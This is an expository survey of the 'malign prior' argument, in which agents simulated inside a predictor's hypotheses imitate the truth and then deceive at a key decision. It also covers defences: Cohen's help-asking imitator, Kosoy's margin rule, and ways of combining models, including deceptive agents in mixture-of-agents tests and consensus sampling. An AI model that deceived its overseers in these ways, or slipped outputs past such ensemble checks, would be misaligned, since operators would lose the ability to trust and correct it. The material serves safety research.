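The best-known case concerns the *Solomonoff prior*, which applies the program-length weights described earlier to every possible program, however long it takes to run. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 post that this prior is "malign", because some of its short programs contain reasoners with goals of their own. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) reviews the argument, which runs as follows:

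1. A short program can simulate a whole universe. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes to write, depending on the programming language.
2. The prior doesn't penalize running time, so some of these universes run long enough for intelligent agents to evolve.
3. The program also needs a rule for turning its universe into a string of bits, such as reading one cell at regular intervals. Agents who discover that their universe has simple laws can guess which cells a short rule would read, and take control of them.
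4. The agents simulate other universes and look for someone who is using the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision. They then write out the data that this person has seen.
5. The program's output now matches the data, so it survives while most other programs drop out. When the important decision comes, the agents write whatever continuation serves their goals.

For example, someone might use the prior to decide which program to run next, and the agents could answer with a program that carries out their own wishes.

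The shortest description of something can be indirect. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of code ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type the command `exec` with each letter repeated ten times, and use it to run ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that reproduces a person's data might work by simulating a different universe whose inhabitants are studying that person.

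Xu guesses that a suitable universe would take about 16 bytes to describe: 6 for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the reading rule. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because the small patterns he cites only grow forever or, in a related game, copy themselves, which is far short of evolving intelligent life.

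### The ratio after the data arrive

Suppose that an accurate program of A bits and a malign program of M bits have both predicted all the data so far equally well. Equal predictions leave the ratio of two weights alone, so the odds of malign to accurate are still what the prior made them:

malign weight / accurate weight = 2^(A − M)

If the accurate program is 1,000 bits long, its prior weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A malign program of 1,010 bits starts at about 10⁻³⁰⁴, and one of 990 bits at about 10⁻²⁹⁸. All three weights are negligible, but once the data have eliminated every program except the accurate one and the malign one, the malign program has about a thousandth of the total weight if it is 1,010 bits long and nearly all of it if it is 990 bits long.

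| Length of the malign program | Its share of the surviving weight |
|---|---|
| 100 bits longer than the accurate one | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 10 bits longer | 0.001 |
| The same | 0.5 |
| 10 bits shorter | 0.999 |
| 100 bits shorter | all but about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

The argument therefore depends on malign programs being about as short as accurate ones, or shorter. It isn't enough to show that the prior contains malign programs, or that they are short in absolute terms.

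Xu's estimates don't quite establish this premise. He reasons that a person making an important decision would have at least a megabyte of data, so any program that fits the data must be about that long, and adding a universe of agents would lengthen it only slightly, by 10 to 1,000 bytes. But an extra 1,000 bytes is 8,000 bits, which divides a program's weight by 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ however long the rest of it is, unless the agents save those bits somewhere else.

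Christiano and Xu think the agents gain their advantage by focusing on the data they care about. The agents care only about people who use a version of the prior that favors their universe, which Xu puts at between one universe in a million and one in a billion. They also care only about important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Ignoring everything else lets them give the remaining data a probability 10⁹ to 10¹² times higher, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. A program that simulates physics and reads off a camera lacks this advantage because nothing in it singles out data that anyone will act on.

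### Objections that the review answers

In the proof by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, a program that predicts accurately and then switches is longer than one that never switches, because the switch is extra code. A natural objection is that this must be true of any program that switches. Xu replies that the malign program contains no switching code. Its length comes only from specifying the laws that produced the agents, who decide through their own reasoning to predict well and then deceive.

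The agents may also be unable to control the output. A short rule might start reading at the first time step, long before any agents exist, and the agents can't tell from inside their universe which rule applies. Xu answers that accurate programs also have to specify a starting time, and that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The agents can also write the same message through many likely channels at once. This works only if short reading rules more often pick out places that agents can control than they pick out one particular camera, and nobody has measured either frequency.

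The influence of different universes might cancel out, since their inhabitants would want different things. Xu thinks that a single universe would usually dominate any given decision, because a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length. If a hundred universes had equal influence, the inhabitants of each could act with a probability of 1%, which would take only about 6.6 bits.

Xu also considers two changes to the prior. The first, the *speed prior*, penalizes slow programs, so a program that evolves a civilization and has it simulate others gets less weight. But a program that simulates a universe with very fast agents might still outweigh the alternatives, and Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, has argued that even fast programs could be malign. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search briefly for a predictor and run the one found.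 That predictor need not be as fast as possible, so it would have time for malign reasoning.

The other change is to choose the programming language at the last moment, using precise historical data. Agents who couldn't foresee the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain from targeting people whose version of the prior favors them. Xu notes that this assumes the history is hard to simulate and that agents in different universes can't coordinate.

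### How many bits does it take to locate an observer?

In 2022, Charlie Steiner tried to count the bits on both sides. He expected to find the prior harmless but concluded that it was malign. A short, accurate program would simulate the whole universe from simple laws and then specify which observer in it received the data, because describing the Earth's roughly 10⁵¹ electrons directly would take far too many bits. The laws might take a few hundred bits and the design of a simple computer a few thousand, so most of the program's bits would be used to pick out one observer from all the similar ones.

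A malign program also has to pick out its target, but only from among people who use the Solomonoff prior. If only one person in a universe ever uses it, the malign program needs far fewer bits to do this and gets more weight. If every similar observer uses it, both programs need about the same number of bits to find their target, and the malign one gets less weight because the rest of it takes more bits to specify. So the first person to use the prior for a very important decision would be the most exposed.

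Steiner doesn't think this matters for AI safety, because nobody can run the Solomonoff prior. A practical approximation couldn't simulate the agents' universe, and it would be hard to infer what they want by any other means.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, reports moving in the same direction as Steiner, though less far. He calls the universe where someone uses the prior Predictoria and the universe of the would-be manipulators Adversaria. Wei Dai, whom he quotes, assumes for simplicity that both have the same laws, and compares these lengths:

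real Predictoria = laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + pointer to the planet

simulated Predictoria = laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + pointer to the simulation

Dai argues that the two lengths are nearly equal, so a trillion simulations run by Adversaria would together vastly outweigh the real planet. However, specifying one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides the weight of each by about a trillion. A comment below Wyeth's post likewise denies that a trillion simulations count for a trillion times as much as one. The comparison still depends on whether a simulation is easier to locate than a real planet.

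Wyeth used to think that a program simulating Adversaria couldn't be shorter than an accurate one, since the simulators also have to specify the planet. He changed his mind because the Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that its data come from a decision-maker. The data could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so an accurate program needs extra bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to a robot or a brain. Adversaria's simulators would simulate only decision-makers, so its programs can leave out most of those bits. Wyeth can't tell whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify Adversaria's own physics.

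He also lists what Adversaria would need. Its laws have to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there without extra code, early enough that the program can specify the time briefly. The inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes, have plenty of spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals elsewhere. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

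Experience would weaken the threat too, though slowly. The agents would intervene at moments that are important and easy to describe, and there are few of those. At most 2,047 moments can be described in 10 bits or fewer, because only 2,047 binary strings are that short. Each time such a moment passes without interference, hypotheses that predicted interference lose weight. Wyeth thinks the remaining possibilities could still influence a predictor for many years, especially around important decisions.

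One commenter on Wyeth's post doubts that the attack could succeed, because the mixture's total expected error has a limit. Another replies that a malign hypothesis can stay well within that limit by making only a few errors, at chosen moments. The reply is right, because for a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound allows a total of 693 nats, which is more than enough for one disastrous prediction.

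### Does the problem depend on the Solomonoff prior?

The problem may not be specific to the Solomonoff prior. *Malign Prior Arguments*, by abramdemski, collects several posts, including one by David Matolcsi (2024) whose title describes the Solomonoff version as a special case of a simpler argument. If the problem came only from that prior's odd idea of simplicity, it would have little bearing on any predictor someone could build.

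A long review below Xu's post also treats the problem as general. The reviewer imagines a powerful mind that wakes up in a strange world and asks why it is this being rather than some other person or thing. The laws of the world don't explain this, but a simulation run from that being's point of view would, so the mind adopts that hypothesis and starts trying to please the simulators. On this account, an attack requires only three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would want.

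A reader replied that he could hardly imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, because he would always doubt whether he should be thinking about it at all. He suggested that an AI could decline to act whenever its motives conflict. The reviewer answered that a system that stops at every small conflict would never act. If it tolerates small conflicts, he argued, the malign hypotheses astronomically outweigh the true hypothesis because they explain so much more of the data.

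A commenter on Wyeth's post, linking to Matolcsi's post, objects that a hypothesis on which every possible universe exists predicts everything, so a predictor could never learn from it what its simulators want. Wyeth replies that if Adversaria were the only universe of its kind, the prior would predict its inhabitants' values, at least in principle. Several such universes might still push in a common direction without coordinating. This makes the attack conceivable but doesn't provide an estimate of its weight.

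### An imitator that asks for help

In 2021 the debate shifted from whether malign hypotheses would dominate to what a predictor could do about them. In a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen presented the imitation learner from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a paper he co-wrote, as a way to limit what such hypotheses could accomplish.

At each step, the imitator uses its highest-weighted models of a human demonstrator, and it is more likely to ask the human for help the more their predictions differ. Cohen and colleagues ran a toy test with 531,441 models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to fussy clients. The imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps and never lost a client.

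Christiano replied with a case in which any such system would need a lot of help. There are N equally weighted hypotheses about the human, one true and the rest malign, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one day, unknown in advance, every malign hypothesis implies that the same catastrophic action is correct. On each of the other days, one malign hypothesis implies that the correct action would be catastrophic, while the rest agree with the true hypothesis.

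With twenty hypotheses, nineteen make the same prediction on the first day and one makes a different prediction. The one that differs could be the true hypothesis or a malign one, so the system has to ask. Cohen accepted the conclusion but pointed out that the days differ slightly, because each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. If the day of the joint attack is random, the system asks about 10 times on average and 19 times at worst. Both figures grow in proportion to N, which is one divided by the true hypothesis's weight.

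That is far worse than the usual Bayesian result, in which total error grows only with the logarithm of N. For a million hypotheses, the logarithm is about 14, but the number of questions could approach a million. Christiano thought the true hypothesis's weight would in practice be so small that it would be infeasible to ask a number of questions inversely proportional to it.

### Kosoy's margin rule

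Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered with a sketch of a rule that depends on the ratio of malign weight to true weight. She assumed that every hypothesis makes definite yes-or-no predictions, written as 0 or 1, and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The system discards every hypothesis below δ at the start, and the malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. Let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The rule is:

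- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, answer 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, answer 1.
- Otherwise, ask the human.

Because the weight of the malign hypotheses in the Bayesian mixture is bounded, deleting all of them would change the difference between p₀ and p₁ by at most ε. An answer that leads by more than ε would therefore still lead without them. With ε = 0.05, the system answers 0 if p₀ is 0.30 and p₁ is 0.22, but asks if p₁ is 0.27.

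Kosoy compares the original prior weights without rescaling them to sum to one. This matters because Bayesian reweighting can greatly increase the malign share. If the surviving hypotheses had a combined prior weight of 0.06, malign ones could account for as much as 0.05, or 83% of the total. The system would then answer only if the losing side had a weight below 0.005. Once the surviving weight falls to ε or below, the system answers only if every remaining hypothesis agrees, so disagreement from the true hypothesis is enough to prevent an answer.

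The number of questions has two parts. While much more than ε of the weight survives, the system asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. It takes about log₂(1/ε) such questions to bring the surviving weight down to ε. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so there can be roughly ε/δ further questions. The total is about

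log(1/ε) + ε/δ

The table shows the totals for ε = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

| True hypothesis's weight, δ | ε/δ | Questions, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1 | 21 |
| 2⁻²³ | 8 | 28 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 1,024 | 1,044 |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 2⁻¹²⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

In Christiano's case with twenty hypotheses, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.95, so the ratio is 19, which equals the worst case above.

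Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a Bayesian predictor and a human who always acts predictably. For a human who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow like ε²/δ², because malign hypotheses could then make small shifts in probability that are hard to tell from chance. If ε/δ were 1,024, that would mean about a million questions. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over so easily.

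The rule also assumes that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe and that asking the human is never dangerous. As another comment in the discussion notes, a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

### Is the ratio modest or astronomical?

Cohen thought an overhead proportional to ε/δ would be tolerable. Christiano assigned a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Asking 2¹⁰⁰ questions at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

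A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ in prior weight corresponds to a difference of only 100 bits in length. Christiano observed that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for an accurate one to be 100 bits longer than a malign one. That difference would be one part in ten billion, and he saw no reason to expect the two lengths to match so closely.

Cohen was optimistic partly because he expected data to eliminate hypotheses quickly. If the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he expected at least half of the models that outweigh the true one to have predicted something else. If every observation eliminated half of the rival weight, a true hypothesis with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would catch up after about 1,000 observations. Christiano accepted that this would happen for a while, but it has to stop once the surviving rivals are competent malign hypotheses. These make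 almost no errors until a deliberate one, so until then the ratio of their weight to the true hypothesis's weight barely changes.

Kosoy first argued that a large ratio would hardly matter, because it could arise only if the laws of physics were much easier to describe as part of a malign simulation. In that case, we would almost certainly be living in one and have bigger problems than AI. She later retracted this argument because a simulation hypothesis can gain its advantage on the *bridge rules*, even if it explains the laws no better. Bridge rules connect a model of the world to the data that the predictor receives. The same advantage changed Wyeth's mind four years later.

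She then proposed a prior that would remove the advantage. It gives more weight to laws of physics that are short programs, and to bridge rules that are easy to compute. The bridge rule is a random machine that turns the simulated world into data. Its number of internal states is limited, but is drawn from a distribution that allows very large numbers. Long bridge rules then lose little prior weight as long as they are easy to compute, so a malign hypothesis gains little by shortening them.

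Christiano found this approach "kind of scary", since an attacker might exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. He preferred a predictor that reasons as well as the agents inside its hypotheses and so notices whatever they notice. Kosoy replied that most flaws would not help an attacker, because a prior biased towards some kind of universe would raise the weights of both true and malign hypotheses. Neither calculated ε/δ for any realistic prior, so the figure of 2¹⁰⁰ illustrates a worry about a small difference in length and isn't an estimate.

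### Must a malign hypothesis contain the truth?

Cohen had a more direct reason to expect a small ratio. To predict well, a malign hypothesis has to compute the right answer, and it also has to determine when to depart from it. The part that computes the right answer is itself a hypothesis, and Cohen thought it must be shorter than the whole.

If he is right, the ratio ε/δ is small. Suppose every malign hypothesis is the true program plus some extra code, and no extra code is the beginning of another. Adding k bits to the true program multiplies its weight by 2⁻ᵏ, and these factors sum to at most one over all the possible additions. The malign hypotheses together then weigh no more than the true one, so ε/δ is at most 1 and Kosoy's rule needs only one question beyond the logarithmic part.

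Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program itself. A short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. For example, a few lines of code can compute a table of a billion digits and use it to answer questions. The table is part of the calculation, but writing it out as a separate program would take a billion digits.

Cohen's response is to keep the few lines that generate the table and drop everything malign. This works in the table example because the generating code has no goals. Christiano recognized this move and said the real difficulty lies in this step. If one could always extract the method that a malign agent uses to compress the data, the simplest accurate hypothesis would never be malign, and nobody would need a further defense. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on defenses in case it was wrong.

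Whether extraction works depends on where the malign behavior comes from. It clearly works for a program with a switch written into it, since deleting the switch leaves a shorter, honest program. It is much less clear that it works for a program that simulates a universe, because the agents inside worked out the method of prediction and the code doesn't contain it explicitly. An honest version would have to run the same universe, find the agents' best prediction, and output that instead of what they chose to send. The instructions for finding that prediction might take more bits than a simple reading rule that the agents deliberately exploit. The subroutine argument therefore rules out the crudest malign hypotheses but not the kind that Christiano described in 2016.

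### How many malign hypotheses, and when would they err?

The number of questions the human must answer depends on both the number of malign hypotheses and their weight. Cohen noted that one question is enough to stop a single malign hypothesis with a million times the true one's weight, because it loses that weight as soon as the human contradicts it. Christiano answered that when malign hypotheses have more weight, there are also more of them. If one malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding meaningless bits to it produces around 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are still shorter than the true program.

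Those variants would require many questions to the human only if they erred at different times, since a single question eliminates all the hypotheses that make the same error. Cohen expected many of them to err together, because some moments are much better for an attack than others. Spreading the errors out would exhaust the human's patience, but only the hypotheses that erred later would benefit, so each would do better if another erred first.

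Christiano thought that competent hypotheses would spread out their attacks anyway. Suppose that an operator can ask a billion questions and faces a billion malign hypotheses. If the operator doesn't ask at one of the billion best moments for an attack, some hypothesis could attack then, so the operator should expect at least as much harm as the billionth-best attack would do. Cohen objected that the operator doesn't choose beforehand when to ask. The imitator asks when the hypotheses it consults disagree, so a malign hypothesis can't find an unguarded moment while the true hypothesis is also in the consulted group.

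Hubinger suggested that the malign hypotheses could instead cooperate by copying the true hypothesis until it dropped out of the group, and then all deviate at once. Cohen replied that the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to drop out if α, the threshold for joining the group, is low enough. The limit given earlier supports his reply, since the chance of the true hypothesis dropping out is at most α divided by its prior weight.

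That protection can require many requests for help when the true hypothesis's prior weight is tiny. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, which the programmers have to estimate. The group can hold up to 1/α hypotheses at once, and each of them can make the imitator ask for help. If the prior weight is 2⁻¹²⁰ and α is a thousand times smaller, the group can hold more than 10³⁹ hypotheses.

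## How do other ways of combining members limit a deviant?

Averaging probabilities caps a deviant member's influence at its weight. Multiplying probabilities removes this cap, and so does letting a language model read the members' answers and write its own. Releasing only what several members would have said tightens the cap, but leaves some answers missing and discards some good ones. An operator can also keep learning from members' records, as Bayesian reweighting does, while limiting how much influence a member can gain from a good record.

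### Logarithmic pools

A *logarithmic pool* raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to sum to one across outcomes. Before rescaling, the logarithm of each product is the weighted average of the members' log probabilities.

Suppose nineteen honest members give an action a 0.9 chance of causing harm, and the deviant member, with a weight of 0.05, gives it zero. Before rescaling, the two outcomes get

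harm: 0.9^0.95 × 0^0.05 = 0

no harm: 0.1^0.95 × 1^0.05 = 0.112

After rescaling, the pool is certain that the action is harmless. A uniform average would have put the risk at 0.855. Giving the deviant a smaller weight wouldn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. With more than two outcomes, the deviant can assign zero probability to all but one, and the pool then becomes certain of that one unless another member has assigned it zero.

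An operator can restore a limit by forbidding extreme probabilities. If every member must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, the deviant member in this example can lower the risk only to 0.851. A large upward push then moves the pool less than it moves an average. If the honest members put a risk at 0.001 and the deviant member says 0.999, the pool rises to 0.002, while the average rises to 0.051. A member with a weight of 0.05 changes the pool's odds by a factor of about two when it moves from one end of the permitted range to the other. If the limits were one in a million away from 0 and 1, the factor would be about four. The restriction also affects honest members that have good reason to be more certain than it allows.

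### When a language model writes the combined answer

In a *mixture of agents*, several language models answer a question, others read those answers and improve on them, and an aggregator model writes the final reply. The method doesn't weight the agents, so a deviant agent's influence depends on how persuasive its answer is to the models that read it. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured this influence with two layers of three agents each, followed by an aggregator.

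One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The aggregator had no access to the passage and relied on what the agents wrote. Truthful agents had the right answer and argued for it without stating it. A deceptive agent argued for a wrong answer. A stronger version, called an opposer, also argued against the right one. The other test, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 general questions and scores a system by how often a judge model prefers its answers to those of a GPT-4 model, with an adjustment for length. In that test, the deceptive agent argued for the opposite conclusion and could invent evidence.

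| Test and aggregator | All agents truthful | One deceptive agent | Aggregator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, passage split among the agents, Mixtral-8x22B | 92.8% | 44.3% | 37.9% |
| Reading, full passage, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 71.8% | 32.7% |
| Reading, full passage, Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Reading, full passage, Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-70B | 49.2% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

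All the reading results in the table are for an opposer in the second layer. The worst case that Wolf and colleagues found was a fall of 48.5 points, from 92.8% to 44.3%. If the system had released the answer of one of the three second-layer agents, picked at random, replacing one truthful agent could have lowered accuracy by at most 33 points. With the full passage and a stronger aggregator, the loss was under 10 points. A good aggregator can therefore resist a deceptive agent better than random selection would, but it is not guaranteed to.

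In the split-passage setting, Wolf and colleagues also removed the deceptive agent together with its part of the passage. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, so the false arguments had lowered accuracy more than the missing information did.

The harm also depended on which layer the deceptive agents were in. With the 70B aggregator, three opposers cut accuracy to 23.2% when placed in the first layer, but only to 64.2% in the second. The second-layer opposers had read truthful answers, which weakened their arguments. When Wolf and colleagues made them ignore those answers, the opposers closest to the aggregator did the most harm.

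Wolf and colleagues tried four defenses on their strongest single-agent attack in the reading test:

- Running the aggregator on every subset of the second-layer responses and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. Three responses have seven non-empty subsets, and the deceptive response is in four of them, so it can still affect most of the votes.
- Sorting the responses into two groups by similarity and discarding the smaller group raised it to 82%.
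- Running the aggregator on the subsets, then grouping its answers and discarding the smaller group, raised it to 80%.
- Telling the aggregator which response belonged to which group, without discarding any, raised it only to 55%.

On AlpacaEval, both methods that discard the smaller group brought the score back to about 50%. They rely on the truthful responses being similar and in the majority. If two of the three second-layer agents gave the same false answer, the filter would probably discard the truthful one.

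### The median

For a yes-or-no event, the operator can take the median of the members' probabilities instead of the mean. If the nineteen honest members all put a risk at 0.001, the median stays at 0.001 whatever the deviant member reports, while the mean can reach 0.051. Here, ten members would have to collude to move the median.

When honest members disagree, however, the deviant member can move the median more than it can move the mean. Suppose ten honest members say 0.1 and nine say 0.9. If the deviant member says 0.1, the median is 0.1. If it says 0.9, the two middle values are 0.1 and 0.9, so the median is 0.5. The same switch moves the mean by only 0.04. With one deviant member among twenty, the median stays within the range of the honest answers, but that range may be wide.

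The median also discards useful warnings. If one honest member detects a danger and estimates the risk at 0.9 while the other nineteen estimate it at 0.001, the mean is 0.046. A system with a threshold of 0.01 would block the action if it used the mean, but would allow it if it used the median, which is 0.001.

Kalai and colleagues extend the median to models that produce text or images. For each possible output, they take the median of the probabilities that the models give it, and then rescale. If most of the models are safe, this median always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give. The *risk*, meaning the probability of an unsafe output, is then at most

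(sum of the safe models' risks) / (overlap of the safe models)

The *overlap* of the safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. It ranges from 0 for models that never produce the same output to 1 for identical models. If two of three models are safe, each of those two has a risk of 0.001, and their overlap is 0.5, then the median distribution has a risk of at most 0.004. But nobody knows an efficient way to draw outputs from the median distribution.

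### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *consensus sampling*, an algorithm that needs only to draw outputs from each model and look up their probabilities. The operator has k models and chooses a number s of them that the guarantee will count on as safe, without saying which, and a maximum number of rounds R. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output.
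2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives this output, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest by the average of all k. Release the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the algorithm doesn't release the output, discard it and start another round. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose nineteen honest models each give a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and the deviant model gives it 1. One round draws this answer with probability 0.05095, the average over all twenty. With s = 19, the nineteen smallest probabilities average 0.001, so once the answer is drawn, the algorithm releases it with probability 0.001/0.05095, or about 0.02. The chance of both drawing and releasing it is 0.001. The average over all twenty cancels out, so an output's chance of release in any one round is the average of its s smallest probabilities.

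For any output, the s smallest probabilities average no more than the probabilities from any s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and over R rounds guarantees a risk of at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the other k − s models do. In the example, five rounds give a risk of at most 0.005, compared with 0.051 for the uniform average.

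Kalai and colleagues also show that the unsafe models' entire influence is equivalent to choosing one of R outputs drawn from the safe models or abstaining. This choice among R + 1 options carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or two bits for R = 3. The unsafe models can therefore still select the worst of a few ordinary answers, but they can't insert a long message of their own.

Lowering s makes the output safer but abstention more common. With s = 1, the algorithm uses the lowest probability that any model gives each output, much as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation learner does. A single deviant model can then force abstention every time by giving zero probability to every output the others would produce. With twenty models and s = 19, it can't do this if the honest models mostly agree.

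Consensus sampling also suppresses correct answers when only one model gives them a high probability. If one of twenty models gives the right answer to a hard question probability 0.9 and the rest give it 0.001, each round releases that answer with probability only 0.001. Bayesian reweighting would increase such a model's weight if it were repeatedly right. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

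### The image experiment

Kalai and colleagues ran consensus sampling on the three image sources described earlier, with 30 prompts and s = 2. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Abstention rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.53) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.56) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.42) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) |
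| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.27) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) |

Finding zero unsafe pictures in 30 prompts is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 12%. The mathematics of the setup is a much stronger reason for confidence, because the chance of releasing a doctored picture is about as small as the chance that an ordinary source would produce exactly that picture.

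The setup was also about as easy as possible. The two ordinary sources were the same model, Janus-Pro-7B, so they overlapped completely. For any given prompt and key, the planted source gave probability 1 to a single doctored picture, which made that picture very easy to identify. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, not a test against optimized attacks.

The abstention rates can be predicted from the setup. The planted source gives any ordinary picture a probability of zero, and each ordinary source gives it the same probability p. The two smallest probabilities therefore average p/2, so each round has a 50% chance of releasing an ordinary picture. The expected abstention rates for one to four rounds are 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The observed rates are all slightly lower but within their intervals. At a true rate of 0.0625, there is about a 14% chance of seeing no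 abstentions in 30 prompts, so the zero at R = 4 was partly luck.

### The need for overlap

Separately developed language models can write equally good answers in different words, and consensus sampling abstains if their outputs rarely coincide. If a majority of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − overlap/s)^R

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of the three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, so the limit after R rounds is 0.9^R. The limit falls below 10% after 22 rounds, but that many rounds also allow a risk of up to 22 times the safe models' average.

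Small differences in style can greatly reduce the overlap between two models over a long text. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between the same two punctuation styles, and one picks the first style 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap on a single choice is 0.8. If they make each choice independently, the overlap falls to about 0.04 after 100 choices and below 0.0001 after 500. With an overlap of 0.04, bringing the limit on abstention below 10% would take more than 100 rounds. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to keep to the style it started with, which slows this decline. They still regard low overlap as a crucial limitation, and cite experiments in which even identically trained models had little overlap.

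Low overlap is much less of a problem for short, constrained answers. If two members put the risk of an action at 0.2 and 0.3, their overlap is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards one standard distribution. For example, several large models could each write a short hint, and a small model that is unlikely to hide anything in its output could use the hints to write the answer.

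### Reliable consensus sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes *reliable consensus sampling*, a version that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected output. If all the rounds fail, it shortlists up to s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, then releases the output with the highest total.

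This adds a term to the limit on risk:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Z is the chance that a round releases something, and ρ is the chance that the forced choice at the end is unsafe. The paper treats the added term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but it shrinks slowly when the models rarely overlap, which is also when consensus sampling abstains most. If Z is 0.02, the factor (1 − Z)^R is still 0.67 after twenty rounds.

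The forced choice can also favor a deviant model, because a model that gives its own output a probability of 1 raises that output's total. With R = 1, the algorithm releases its only candidate, accepted or not, so it is no safer than the uniform mixture. With R = 4 and the three image sources above, the algorithm would release a doctored picture about 3.7% of the time.

The paper's experiments used simulated models. The safe models' distributions came from the outputs of three Qwen models on standard sets of harmful requests, and the unsafe models' distributions were altered versions of these. When unsafe models were in the minority, consensus sampling returned a safe model's answer in 20.4% of runs and abstained in 71.8%. The new algorithm returned a safe model's answer in 82.9% of runs and never abstained.

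If the first of those safe rates counts abstentions as failures, as it seems to, consensus sampling returned an unsafe model's answer in 7.8% of runs, compared with 17.1% for the new algorithm. Among released answers, the share from unsafe models was about 28% with consensus sampling and 17% with the new algorithm. Which comparison matters depends on whether the operator can accept getting no answer. Both comparisons are based on which kind of model wrote the answer, not on whether the answer was harmful.

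Another version uses feedback. If someone later judges an answer unsafe, the algorithm finds the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar requests. In simulations, about 90% of the models this method flagged were unsafe.

### A ceiling on weights

Excluding a model after a bad answer is a crude way of learning from the record. An operator who wants the accuracy of Bayesian reweighting can keep updating the weights but cap each one. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) gives a procedure that sets the largest weights to the cap and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that all the weights still sum to one.

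With a ceiling of 0.2 on each member's weight, the weight of the deviant member that predicts better by 0.001 nats per round reaches 0.2 after about 1,560 rounds and stays there, instead of rising to 0.999. If that member then reports zero risk for the action whose risk the honest members estimate at 0.5, the mixture's risk estimate is 0.4 and the system blocks the action. Under unrestricted Bayesian reweighting, the estimate was 0.0004.

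The ceiling applies to each member separately, so three colluding members could hold 0.6 between them and five could hold all the weight.

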